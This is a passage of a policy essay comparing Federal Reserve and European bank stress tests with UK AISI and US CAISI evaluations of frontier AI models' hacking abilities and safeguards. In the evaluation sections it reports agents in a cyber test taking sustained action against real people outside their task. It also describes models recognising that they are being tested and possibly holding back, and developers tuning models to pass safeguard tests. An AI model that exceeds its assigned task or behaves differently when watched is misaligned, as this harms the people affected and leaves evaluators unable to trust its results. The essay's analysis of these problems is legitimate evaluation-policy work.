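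The evaluation also checked the developer's claims about its own model. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and had not made public, the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. A developer can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so a private one is a better check. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) similarly recommends that banks and supervisors run their own models side by side.

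In safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack but stated no malicious intent. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so tests that use only prompts give a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

### The two kinds of test, part by part

| | The Fed's stress test | Published AISI and CAISI evaluations | The US classified process |
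|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A recession written by the Fed | Tasks, budgets and safeguard settings chosen by the testers | Secret |
| Measuring instrument | The Fed's models, with data that banks must supply | Public bodies' own tests, plus tests by universities and AI developers | A classified government benchmark |
| Unit | Capital as a percentage of RWA | Tasks solved, runs completed, or months behind the leading models | Secret |
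| Pass mark | 4.5% CET1 at the lowest point | None | A secret threshold for "covered" status |
| Result of a bad score | Normally a higher capital requirement | Nothing fixed in advance | Voluntary government access, then a limited release |
| Timing | The same exercise for all participating banks | Model by model | Model by model, before release |

The Fed's scenario sets out everything that goes wrong in the outside world. In an AI evaluation, the scenario also includes elicitation, which is how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and it attributes its unusually low SWE-Bench Verified scores to similar choices. A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a low score doesn't show that it can't, because the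 tester may have given up too early or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Bank stress tests have a milder version of this problem, because the Fed does not need to elicit losses from a loan portfolio.

AI tests also quickly become too easy. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, against a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had done so, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI had a similar problem with its shorter hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models had success rates near 100% on the longest of them.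 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

The Fed can make its stress test harder by assuming a higher unemployment rate in the hypothetical recession. Experts need time to build a harder cyber range, and once every strong model completes it, the score no longer shows which model is more capable or how much more each could do.

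Unlike a bank stress test, which simulates a recession, an AI evaluation can itself cause harm because it runs the system whose dangers it is trying to measure. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. Such realism makes the results more informative but can also make the test more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

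The Fed uses its own models to calculate losses, whereas CAISI relies partly on tests built by others. CAISI built PortBench and CTF-Archive, but ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and CAISI credits SWE-Bench Verified to OpenAI, one of the developers it was testing. A public body can properly run and judge someone else's test, but an evaluation is fully government-run only if the tasks also belong to the public body. If the tasks are kept private, developers also cannot practise on them.

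The choice of unit affects what a comparison shows. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but loses to it at building attacks, so which model is more dangerous depends on the skill an attacker needs. AISI has also expressed results as time. It found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in early and mid-2025. This lag helps defenders estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a similar ability. It doesn't show whether the ability is dangerous, since a model can trail the leader by six months and still be good enough to cause serious damage.

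Testing all banks at once lets supervisors compare them under identical conditions and add up the losses for the whole system. AI developers release models throughout the year, so waiting for an annual test would leave new models untested for months. Testing models one at a time is therefore sensible, but it makes them harder to compare. Zero Energy's first published results cover only OpenAI models, although AISI expects to test other developers' models on it. CAISI's scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but the estimates vary in quality. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, its position on the scale had to be estimated from ExploitBench alone and was less certain than those of other models.

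A fixed annual test could still supplement testing at release. It would detect changes in what older models can do with new tools or better prompting, and would show how many companies' models had passed a given level of ability. That number matters because attackers can choose among models. A bank's extra capital protects its depositors whatever other banks do, but one developer's safeguards achieve much less if someone else offers the same ability without them.

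### From a score to a harm, and from a harm to a safeguard

A bank stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical scenario and uses the result to set a capital requirement. If the Fed's models project that a bank will lose 5% of a $40 billion loan book, the loss is $2 billion. For a bank with $60 billion in risk-weighted assets, this lowers the capital ratio by 3.3 percentage points before any income is counted. The buffer formula then uses the final fall in the ratio to set how much extra capital the bank needs. Capital and losses are both measured in dollars, and each dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss.

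GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 has no such path to a requirement. To estimate the harm from releasing a model like it, a regulator would have to compare attacks with and without the model:

**extra harm = (attempts with the model × success rate with it − attempts without × success rate without) × damage per success**

Suppose that without the model, criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year on company networs, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. These numbers are invented. If the model raises the success rate to 2% and the number of attempts stays the same, there are 10 more successful attacks a year and the extra harm is $100 million. If it makes attacks so cheap that criminals try 10,000 times a year, and 20% succeed, there are 1,990 more successful attacks and the extra harm is $19.9 billion. The model's score on the cyber range could be the same in both cases. The score measures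 what one model can do, with its safeguards off, to one simulated network that no security team is watching, but not how many criminals will get past the safeguards, how well real companies defend themselves, or what a successful attack will cost.

The draft guidance on uplift addresses part of this gap, since uplift compares what people can do with a model and without it. But even with a good estimate of harm, a regulator couldn't calculate how much filtering of hacking requests or security around a model's weights to require, because there are no agreed figures for how much harm either prevents.

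Defenders of AI evaluation can fairly reply that the way regulators convert bank test results into capital requirements is less scientific than it looks. The 2009 projections were far off for some banks, economists disagree widely about how much capital is enough, and the 4.5% minimum is partly a convention. Regulators could adopt a convention for AI too, such as requiring specified protections before release for any model that completes a specified range in half its attempts. Developers' own safety frameworks already contain rules roughly like this. The US order also has a threshold, but it is secret and leads only to voluntary access.

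This reply is right that a rule does not have to wait for a perfect estimate of harm. But supervisors can correct a bank convention using actual loan losses, and they would have much weaker evidence for correcting an AI convention. If no disaster followed, the safeguards might have worked, defences elsewhere might have prevented it, or nobody might have tried to cause one.

Other testing rules could start from the harm. The Systemic Risk Centre wants bank supervisors to make more use of reverse stress tests, which begin with a failure and work back to the events that would cause it. An AI tester could begin with a week-long shutdown of a regional hospital network, for example, identify the steps an attacker would find hardest without a model, and test whether a model can do them. Such a test wouldn't give the probability of an attack, but it would tie the score to a particular harm.

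### Judge's case study and the missing backstop

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered experts from eight fields in December 2024 to learn how each field had handled testing, and published their case studies in 2025. Judge wrote the one on bank stress tests. Its most useful lesson for AI is that the value of a test depends on what the regulator can do about the result. Judge credits the rigour of the 2009 test to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury for bailouts, and argues that regulators hesitate to run any public test that might reveal bad news they cannot contain. She also notes that the 2009 test could draw its scenario from hardships the economy was already facing, which later tests could not do.

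Microsoft's own summary of the eight studies, including Judge's, takes a softer view of bank stress tests. It groups them with cybersecurity tests, saying that both may serve more to give insight into risk than to trigger enforcement, unlike the strict tests for aircraft and medicines. This description fits European regulators' exploratory scenarios reasonably well but fits the main US test badly, because a poor result there normally raises a bank's capital requirement by formula. Microsoft develops AI models, so it has an interest in which version governments copy. Its summary is more convincing when it calls for interpretable test results and clear expectations about how they should inform decisions, which is where AI evaluations are weakest.

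The $700 billion fund made a bad result survivable, so an AI equivalent would have to limit the damage after a tester found a dangerous ability. For hacking, the nearest equivalent is a period in which defenders get the model first. The June order contains the elements of this: limited release to trusted partners, and a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. If defenders can fix the worst flaws before attackers get a similar model, a tester can publish an alarming score with less fear of the consequences. Unlike cash for a bank, which can cover the whole shortfall, early access offers only partial protection. Many organisations are slow to install repairs, and no software update protects against a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

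The power to delay a release is another candidate. A tester with that power could publish a bad result while the model was still unreleased. AISI lacks this power, and the US order does not grant it. An open-weight model cannot be held back once it is released, and CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model came out. A government could also promise to compensate developers for delays. This would come closest to the 2009 fund, but it would mean paying companies for building something too dangerous to sell.

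The analogy also fails in a way that helps AI testers, who have less reason to fear publishing high capability scores than bank supervisors had to fear publishing losses. AISI published the Zero Energy result with no fund behind it, and nothing like a bank run followed. A bank that does badly in a stress test may lose its depositors, but a developer whose model does alarmingly well at hacking also gets official evidence of its product's capability, which may even attract customers. Testers therefore get less help from the market, since customers may not punish the developer. A report that a model's safeguards had failed would be more like a bad bank result. It would embarrass the developer and help attackers find the fault, so a tester would want the developer to be able to fix it before publication.

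### Stress tests for markets that use AI

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for AI-themed stress tests of the financial system, a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name. The committee is concerned that many firms may use similar automated models, which could reinforce one another when markets are already under strain, according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that such tests could be "extremely valuable" and suggested including AI-driven scenarios in system-wide market exercises. The Bank has since moved to test these risks, according to QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks*.

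These exercises test whether banks and markets could withstand a shock that AI causes or worsens. They don't examine what a frontier model can do or whether its safeguards work, so a bank could pass one while using a model that would help a hacker. But regulators can express the damage to a bank in money and compare it with the bank's capital, an advantage that AI evaluations lack. The exercises could also use an evaluation like Zero Energy. A regulator might assume that criminals used a model as capable as the one evaluated to attack a payments company, then estimate what the disruption would cost the banks that depend on that company. The regulator would still have to guess how likely the attack was, and the estimate would cover only losses within the financial system.

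## Whether the tested firm should know the test in advance

CAISI keeps the tasks in PortBench private so that AI developers cannot practise on them. The Fed used to keep the models in its bank stress test secret for much the same reason. In October 2025 it published them by a vote of 6 to 1, and in September 2026 it committed, by the same margin, to inviting public comment every year on the scenario and any important change to the models.

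The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal behind the change, lists what banks already knew about the test. The Fed had explained since 2013 how it designed its scenarios, and it released each year's scenario by mid-February. From 2019 it also named the main variables in each model and gave the loss rates that some models produced for hypothetical groups of loans. It did not publish the full equations and coefficients, so a bank could estimate its result roughly but could not calculate it. The 2025 documents give the equations, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations of the 21 models that make up the test.

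### The case for secrecy

The argument against publishing the test is that banks can then arrange their business to do well in it, which lowers their measured risk by more than their real risk. Publication would therefore make the test a worse guide to which banks are safe and leave banks with too little capital.

Hardly anyone disputes that banks can exploit advance knowledge of the test. Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance, and the Fed accepts in its own proposal that banks could use the published models to reduce their capital requirements.

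The second step depends on where the models are wrong. If the Fed's model correctly predicts heavy losses on one type of loan and a bank stops making such loans, the bank becomes safer and has earned its lower requirement. But suppose the model predicts a 4% loss in a recession on two kinds of property loan, while the bank estimates from its own records that it would lose 4% on one kind and 8% on the other. A bank that has read the model can move $10 billion from the first kind to the riskier second kind, which pays more interest. Its projected loss stays at $400 million while its likely loss doubles to $800 million. Without reading the model, the bank wouldn't know which loans the Fed had misjudged.

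Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects banks to make this kind of switch. He also expects more "window dressing", in which a bank temporarily makes its balance sheet look safer for the test.

Barr's best evidence is that some banks began buying "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These short-term contracts would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. He says they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have to keep renewing them, and they would become prohibitively expensive as a real downturn approached.

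The invented bank has $200 billion of RWA and a stress capital buffer of 4.0%, and its capital ratio falls from 12.0% to 8.6% in the test. If it buys a three-month hedge that would pay $2 billion in the Fed's scenario, then, ignoring tax, its lowest ratio rises to 9.6%, its buffer drops to 3.0% and it needs $2 billion less capital. But if a real recession starts six months later, the hedge will have expired and the bank won't be able to afford another. It may also have paid the $2 billion of freed capital out to shareholders.

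The hedges support the first two steps of the argument well. Barr gives no names or exact figures, but he later ran the Fed's bank supervision, and there is little reason to doubt his outline. The hedges support the third step less well, because banks bought them while the Fed's equations were still secret. A bank only needed to know that the next scenario would be another deep recession, as it was every year. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode is therefore at least as good an argument for varying the scenario as for hiding the models.

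The Fed, by contrast, has proposed telling banks more about its scenarios in advance. It would publish guides for many more of the scenario's variables. For example, output in the euro area, Britain and Japan would normally fall to a low point 7.5% below the baseline forecast, though the Fed could choose anything from 5% to 10%. The dollar would normally rise by 15% against the euro, within a range of 5% to 25%. The Fed says these ranges leave it enough room to respond to new risks. Barr thinks the restrictions would make the test easier to game and less able to probe unusual dangers.

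### The worry that every bank will copy the Fed

A second objection to telling banks about the test in advance applies even if none of them try to game it. In 2013 Bernanke warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks imitate the Fed's models instead of developing their own for their own risks. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a Risk.net column on the Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST), cites a 2011 comparison by Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed. Dudley said that supervisors who told banks in detail how to run the test would be like a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never learns whether the child can do the work alone.

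Publishing the models could do two kinds of damage. A bank that relies on the Fed's model has less reason to pay for a second assessment of its risks, so it may miss a danger peculiar to its own business. And if the published models understate the risk of one type of asset, many banks may buy it. Banks that all overlook the same risk are more likely to get into trouble at once than banks that each overlook a different one, and the Fed's model would miss that risk too. The Fed's proposal lists both dangers among its disadvantages.

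The column cites a 2017 working paper from the Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury office, on the tests of 2015 to 2017. The Fed then ran both an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario, and the researchers found a nearly perfect linear relationship between banks' loan-loss rates in the two. A bank's result in the milder scenario therefore predicted its result in the harsher one. The researchers worried that such predictable results would encourage banks to prepare for the test and neglect risks that are harder to detect. This evidence also predates the Fed's publication of its models, and it shows only that banks had an opportunity to aim at the test.

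It has since become harder to find out whether banks are copying. Since 2020 banks have faced only the severely adverse scenario in the main test, so nobody can repeat the 2017 comparison. The Fed used to require every bank with more than $10 billion of assets to run its own version. Now only the eight largest must do so every year and other very big banks every two years, while banks with less than $250 billion are exempt. The column grants that openness may not make banks complacent, but objects that hardly anyone outside the banks and the Fed could tell if it did.

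### The case for publishing

The first argument against secrecy is legal. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule binds anyone. Since 2020 the stress test has fed directly into each bank's capital requirement, using models that the bank was not allowed to see. According to Banking Dive, the banking groups that sued the Fed in December 2024 described the models as "adopted in secret" and the resulting requirements as "vacillating and unexplained".

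This complaint is serious because secrecy, while it helps stop banks from gaming the test, also protects the Fed from criticism. A bank that believes the Fed has overestimated its losses by $3 billion can't show where the mistake is if it can't see the calculation. The public also can't check whether the Fed has adjusted a model to get the result it wanted.

Publishing the models should also help find errors. The Federal Reserve expects academics, analysts and banks to suggest improvements once they can read them. It cites Goldman Sachs's successful 2024 appeal, which concerned the model of banks' revenue, as an example of useful feedback. But Goldman won that appeal under the old rules, so it was possible to find some errors without full disclosure.

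The outsiders who comment may not be a fair sample. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records five comments. Banks have the most to gain from commenting, but no reason to report errors in their own favour. Suppose a model overstates mortgage losses by $1 billion and understates losses on company loans by the same amount, so that the total is right. If banks point out the first error and the Fed corrects it, the total becomes $1 billion too low. Barr calls this a one-way ratchet. The Fed could counter this by looking for the other errors itself, but it would have no help from the banks, which know the loans best.

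The third part of the reply is that a bank that can't predict next year's requirement holds spare capital in case it rises sharply. The groups that sued say this capital could support loans to small businesses. The Fed also argues that greater certainty may make banks more willing to lend, and cites research linking regulatory uncertainty to tighter lending.

Barr agrees that banks will hold less spare capital if the test becomes more predictable, and considers this a drawback because spare capital absorbs losses just as required capital does. Spare capital is wasteful if the requirement is already high enough, but economists' estimates of the right amount vary too widely to settle whether it is. If regulators want banks to hold more capital, though, openly raising the requirement seems better than keeping the test unpredictable.

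### From the lawsuit to the final rule

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios and average the results over two years. It gave the "evolving legal landscape" as a reason, according to the *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report* (2024) from Gibson Dunn, the law firm acting for the banking groups. Gibson Dunn read this as a partial admission that the groups had a point.

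The groups, including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued in Ohio the next day anyway. Van Voris and Levitt report in *Bank groups sue Fed over stress tests, seeking transparency* that the groups asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for 2024, 2025 and 2026 unlawful. They did not ask it to abolish the tests (Bloomberg Government, *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, 2024).

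The Fed proposed the averaging in April 2025. The groups asked for a ruling by 31 October in Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment*. On 24 October the Fed published the models and proposed the yearly comment process. In a statement quoted by FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Michelle Bowman, by then the governor in charge of bank supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

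Barr voted against the package and gave ten reasons. Besides warning of gaming and copying, he objected that a yearly round of comments would slow changes to the models, which would then fall behind as banks invented new products. He had earlier given the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two US mortgage giants, whose stress test had become outdated before 2008. He also said the Fed should have asked whether disclosure was a good idea before disclosing the models, since nobody can "un-disclose" a model.

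Barr also had a more immediate objection, to the model changes the Fed proposed along with the disclosures. He said the new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed replied that changes to its model of banks' revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, and banks would now have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

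Barr dissented again in February, when the Fed froze buffers until 2027. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he argued that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate, because banks would keep requirements based on out-of-date risks.

Bowman said in September that two new provisions had come from public comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* ("Fed passes stress test reform by 6 votes to 1") gives the fullest press account. It reports Bowman's argument that the reform keeps the test robust by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk, and that the public can be surer that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. The banking groups welcomed the rules. Barr cast the only vote against them and warned that they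 would significantly weaken both the test and the banks.

From 2028, a bank that takes the test in consecutive years will have a buffer based on the average of its last two results. The Fed chose that date so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. It expects the reform to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If the buffer is the average of this year's result and last year's, then its change from one year to the next is

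**(this year's result − the result two years ago) / 2**

If results vary at random, this halves the typical change in the buffer. The table shows what happens to two invented banks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's yearly result | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Bank A's averaged buffer | – | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Bank B's yearly result | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Bank B's averaged buffer | – | 3% | 4% | 5% |

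Averaging removes the noise from Bank A's requirement, which is what the banks wanted. But it also delays Bank B's full requirement by a year, even though Bank B really has become riskier.

The reform also contains some protection against gaming. The 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, moves the date of the tested balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September. The Fed would then publish the proposed scenario by 15 October, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), so a bank would see it only after the date of its tested balance sheet. The Fed would also pick the date for testing trading positions from a full year instead of a five-month window, which makes window dressing harder. Under the final rules, banks with large trading books face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed counts the larger loss. This also makes gaming harder, because a hedge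 against one shock may be useless against the other.

These are sensible measures against last-minute tricks, but they do much less about slower gaming, in which a bank spends years building up loans whose risk the published models underestimate. Barr complained that the Fed had accepted that gaming would increase but had not tried to estimate by how much. Buffers are frozen until 2027 and averaging is due in 2028, so nobody will be able to check his predictions for some time.

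### Barr's alternative

Barr would rather the Fed stopped using the test to set capital requirements. In his 2025 speech, he proposed setting buffers by ordinary regulation instead. Most of the smaller banks in the test would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, the current minimum. The giant banks with big trading businesses have usually needed more, so they would face an extra requirement linked to their trading risk. In exceptional cases the Fed could order a particular bank to hold more, as British regulators can.

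The Fed would still run the test and publish each bank's result. But the result would no longer bind banks by formula, so the legal reason for publishing the models would disappear. Supervisors could keep the models secret, change them quickly and run several scenarios a year. If the tests regularly suggested that the fixed requirements were too low, the Fed could raise them through the usual public process. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses, 鲍 reports.

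Barr's plan answers the legal problem because the binding rule is public and the secret test is not binding. He accepts that fixed buffers would fit each bank's own risks less closely. He says less about the political danger. The plan only works if the Fed raises the fixed requirements to replace the capital that banks must now hold because of the test. If the Fed made the test non-binding without raising them, it would lower capital requirements. The plan would also return to supervisors the decision whether to act on a problem they find, whereas the current formula applies automatically.

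### Leakage, tuning and models that notice the test

The Fed decides what to tell banks, while an AI tester has to consider both what the developer knows and what the model has learned. That knowledge can spoil a test in three ways.

If a test, or a discussion of it, is on the internet, a developer may unintentionally train a model on it, and the model can then answer partly from memory. On a test of dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That is a fairly harmless mistake for a regulator, and the developer has a strong incentive to point it out. The mistake is worse on a test of safeguards, because a model that has seen the harmful requests in the test may have learned to refuse those requests and not much else.

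Tuning is the deliberate version, and most resembles the macro hedges. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. A developer that knew all 30 in advance could train its model to refuse every one, or add a filter that catches them. As with a bank's loans, whether this is gaming depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the test. The public is safer if the developer has fixed the general weakness, but if it has only blocked those 30 requests, an attacker just has to reword them.

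Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Even if nobody leaks the test, the model may work this out from an artificial setting or an oddly convenient temptation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model thinks it may be observed in almost every test, its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, although considering the possibility does not mean that it behaves differently as a result.

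| Problem | Error in a test of dangerous abilities | Error in a test of safeguards or behaviour | Does secrecy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Model looks more capable than it is | Model looks safer than it is | Yes, if the tester keeps the questions private from the start |
| Tuning to the test | Model may look less capable than it is | Model looks safer than it is | Yes, mostly |
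| Evaluation awareness | Model looks less capable if it holds back | Model may look safer than it is | Only a little |

Banks have no real equivalent of the last row. A bank's managers can prepare for the Fed's test, but its mortgages don't perform better because they are being tested, whereas an AI model may detect a test and behave better. Secrecy might help slightly, because descriptions of old tests can end up in training data, and new models can learn from them what a test looks like. The other remedies are to make tests more like real use and to compare the results with what models do after release.

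### The unpublished US framework

The White House has kept its test questions secret, along with its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. It finished the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News.

By then more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written to the White House asking it to release the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that the White House had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The signatories argue that this favours the biggest companies, which know the rules while everyone else has to guess.

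There is a decent case for hiding part of the test. Disclosing a classified test of hacking ability could show attackers which techniques US intelligence agencies worry about most, and a developer that had the tasks could tune its model to them. The banks' legal argument against secrecy is also weaker for AI testing, because the framework is voluntary.

But the risk of gaming justifies withholding only the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. It is hard to see how a developer could game a model's score by knowing who decides which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts, what access the government wants or how to dispute a finding. The partial preview is also an odd compromise, because if the framework does contain anything worth gaming, the companies with the most powerful models have seen it. The preview may not have included the classified tasks, but outsiders could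 check only if the framework were published.

In banking, the pressure for openness came from the biggest firms, which went to court to see the test. In AI, the biggest firms have had at least a glimpse of the rules, and campaigners are complaining on behalf of those who haven't seen them.

### What to publish and what to keep back

A public tester can keep the individual tasks private and publish its method, including which abilities it tests, how it scores them, how much time and computing power each model gets, and what follows from a bad score. This is easier for AI than for banking because an AI test consists of separate tasks, and the tester can describe what they measure without revealing them. The results of the Fed's test depend mostly on its equations, so the Fed can publish much less before a bank can calculate its own result.

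Keeping the tasks private is hard, though. When a tester runs a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record the questions, so the tester needs either an agreement about logs or a copy of the model on its own servers. Private tasks can also contain mistakes that nobody outside can find. The tester could let a few independent reviewers see the tasks in confidence. A developer that disputed its score could then appeal to those reviewers, which would give it much of what the banks wanted from the court without showing it the tasks.

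The tester could also rotate the tasks. Suppose it has 200 and draws 40 at random for each model. If a developer has obtained 20 of the 200, it can expect to recognise about four of the 40. With a fixed test of 40 that included the same 20, it would recognise half. Rotation makes scores harder to compare, because one model may get an easier draw than another, but testers can correct for this by estimating each task's difficulty, as CAISI already does. The bigger difficulty is writing enough tasks. Writing 200 short hacking puzzles seems manageable, but building 200 simulated company networks does not, so the most realistic tests will probably have few variants.

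Releasing old tests has the smallest downside of these measures. Once every strong model can complete a test, the tester loses little by publishing it, and outsiders can judge whether it was any good. The Fed can't easily do the same with its stress-test models, because they stay mostly the same from year to year. Some retired AI tests should stay private, such as those that contain working attacks or dangerous biology. For the rest, publishing full transcripts may help later models recognise the next test, so a tester might release the tasks and scores but share the transcripts only with reviewers.

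How much of a test a developer is entitled to see in advance should depend on the consequences of its score. British and American test results are advisory at present, so AI testing already resembles the flexible, non-binding exercise that Barr wants for banks. But under his plan banks would still have to meet a fixed capital requirement whatever the test found, and AI developers face no comparable minimum. If a government could delay a release because of a score, developers could complain about secret rules, as banks have, and they would be right to expect at least a published method and threshold and a way to appeal.

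## The powers and independence a tester needs

Published rules and a right of appeal protect the firm being tested, but they don't make the tester willing or able to find bad news. Bank regulators have run broadly similar stress tests with very different results, and AI policymakers can learn at least as much from the failures as from the success of 2009.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from US lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 1992 Congress gave them a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set part of their required capital with a stress test. The law prescribed much of the scenario and required OFHEO to publish the model.

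OFHEO did not issue the rule containing the model until 2001. The model's estimates were based on data that ended in the 1990s, and OFHEO left them unchanged while lenders gave mortgages to increasingly risky borrowers. Updating the estimates would have meant reopening the rule. The test also largely left out the damage a housing slump would do to the two firms' future income. In its harshest scenario, house prices fell by 13%, compared with about 18% in the real crash.

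Those five percentage points can determine whether selling a house raises enough to repay its mortgage. If a $200,000 house has a $170,000 mortgage, a 13% fall leaves it worth $174,000, so an owner who can't keep up the payments can sell it and repay the loan. An 18% fall leaves it worth $164,000, which doesn't cover the loan, so somebody has to take a loss.

Both firms were still passing the test in mid-2008. The government took control of them that September, and the rescue eventually cost $191 billion.

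OFHEO could inspect both firms, so its main problem was its weak legal and political position rather than access to data. The law set the firms' minimum capital at only 45 cents for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed. Congress also voted on OFHEO's budget every year, which gave the two firms, famous for their lobbying, a way to pressure their regulator.

### Three European tests

The EU first published results for individual banks in July 2010. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, a small coordinating body, reported that 84 of 91 banks had passed and that the other seven needed €3.5 billion between them. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by the end of November Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, mainly because of its banks.

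The new European Banking Authority ran another test in 2011, and eight of 90 banks failed. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% under the adverse scenario, more than twice the required 5%, but needed a state rescue three months later.

Both tests left out the event that investors feared most, a euro-area government defaulting on bonds that banks planned to hold to maturity. Governments had promised that this would not happen, and including it would have contradicted them. The banks supplied the figures, and national supervisors, who had reasons to protect their own countries' banks, did most of the checking. The EU bodies had a few dozen staff and could neither inspect a bank's loans nor order it to raise capital. Dexia also relied heavily on short-term borrowing, a weakness that a test of capital can easily miss.

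In 2014 the ECB was about to become the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks and did not want to inherit hidden losses, so it reviewed the assets of 130 banks before the stress test. More than 6,000 people worked on the exercise, checking individual loan files instead of relying on the banks' totals. The review cut the stated value of the banks' assets by €48 billion. Together, the review and the stress test identified a combined capital shortfall of €25 billion at 25 banks, 12 of which had raised enough capital by the time the results came out.

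Investors found this exercise much more convincing. It still missed things. Spain's Banco Popular passed, then collapsed in 2017 when depositors withdrew their money.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisor had power and information but made too little use of them. The bank's assets passed $50 billion in 2017 and $100 billion in 2020. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018. The bank failed in March 2023, before taking its first full stress test, which was not due until 2024 under the Fed's transition arrangements.

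As the bank grew, the Fed also moved it from one supervisory team to another, which slowed supervision. Examiners still found many problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and nobody had forced it to fix them.

The Fed's review blamed the bank's managers, the Fed's own slow supervisors and a policy shift towards lighter regulation after 2018. Barr had been in charge of supervision for less than a year when he led the review, so he had an interest in blaming earlier policy. But the review also acknowledged the supervisors' delays, which were a failing of his own department.

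### Was central-bank independence decisive?

Nathan Barnard, who wrote a case study of stress tests for AI policymakers, concludes that central banks' independence was critical to credible tests because it let them act quickly without new legislation and resist lobbying by banks. His main evidence comes from comparing OFHEO with the Fed, and the early European tests with the ECB's. He also cites Schneider and colleagues, who found no sign that the Fed went easier on the largest banks, though he doubts that their method can settle the question.

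The four cases differ in more than independence.

| Test | Power to act | Data | Staff | Political independence | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Limited by statute | Good | One small agency | Weak | Too mild, with an outdated model |
| Europe, 2010 and 2011 | None at EU level | Banks' figures, checked nationally | A few dozen at EU level | Weak | No default by a euro-area government |
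| Europe, 2014 | Strong | Loan files checked directly | More than 6,000 people | Strong | Harsher, but no deflation |
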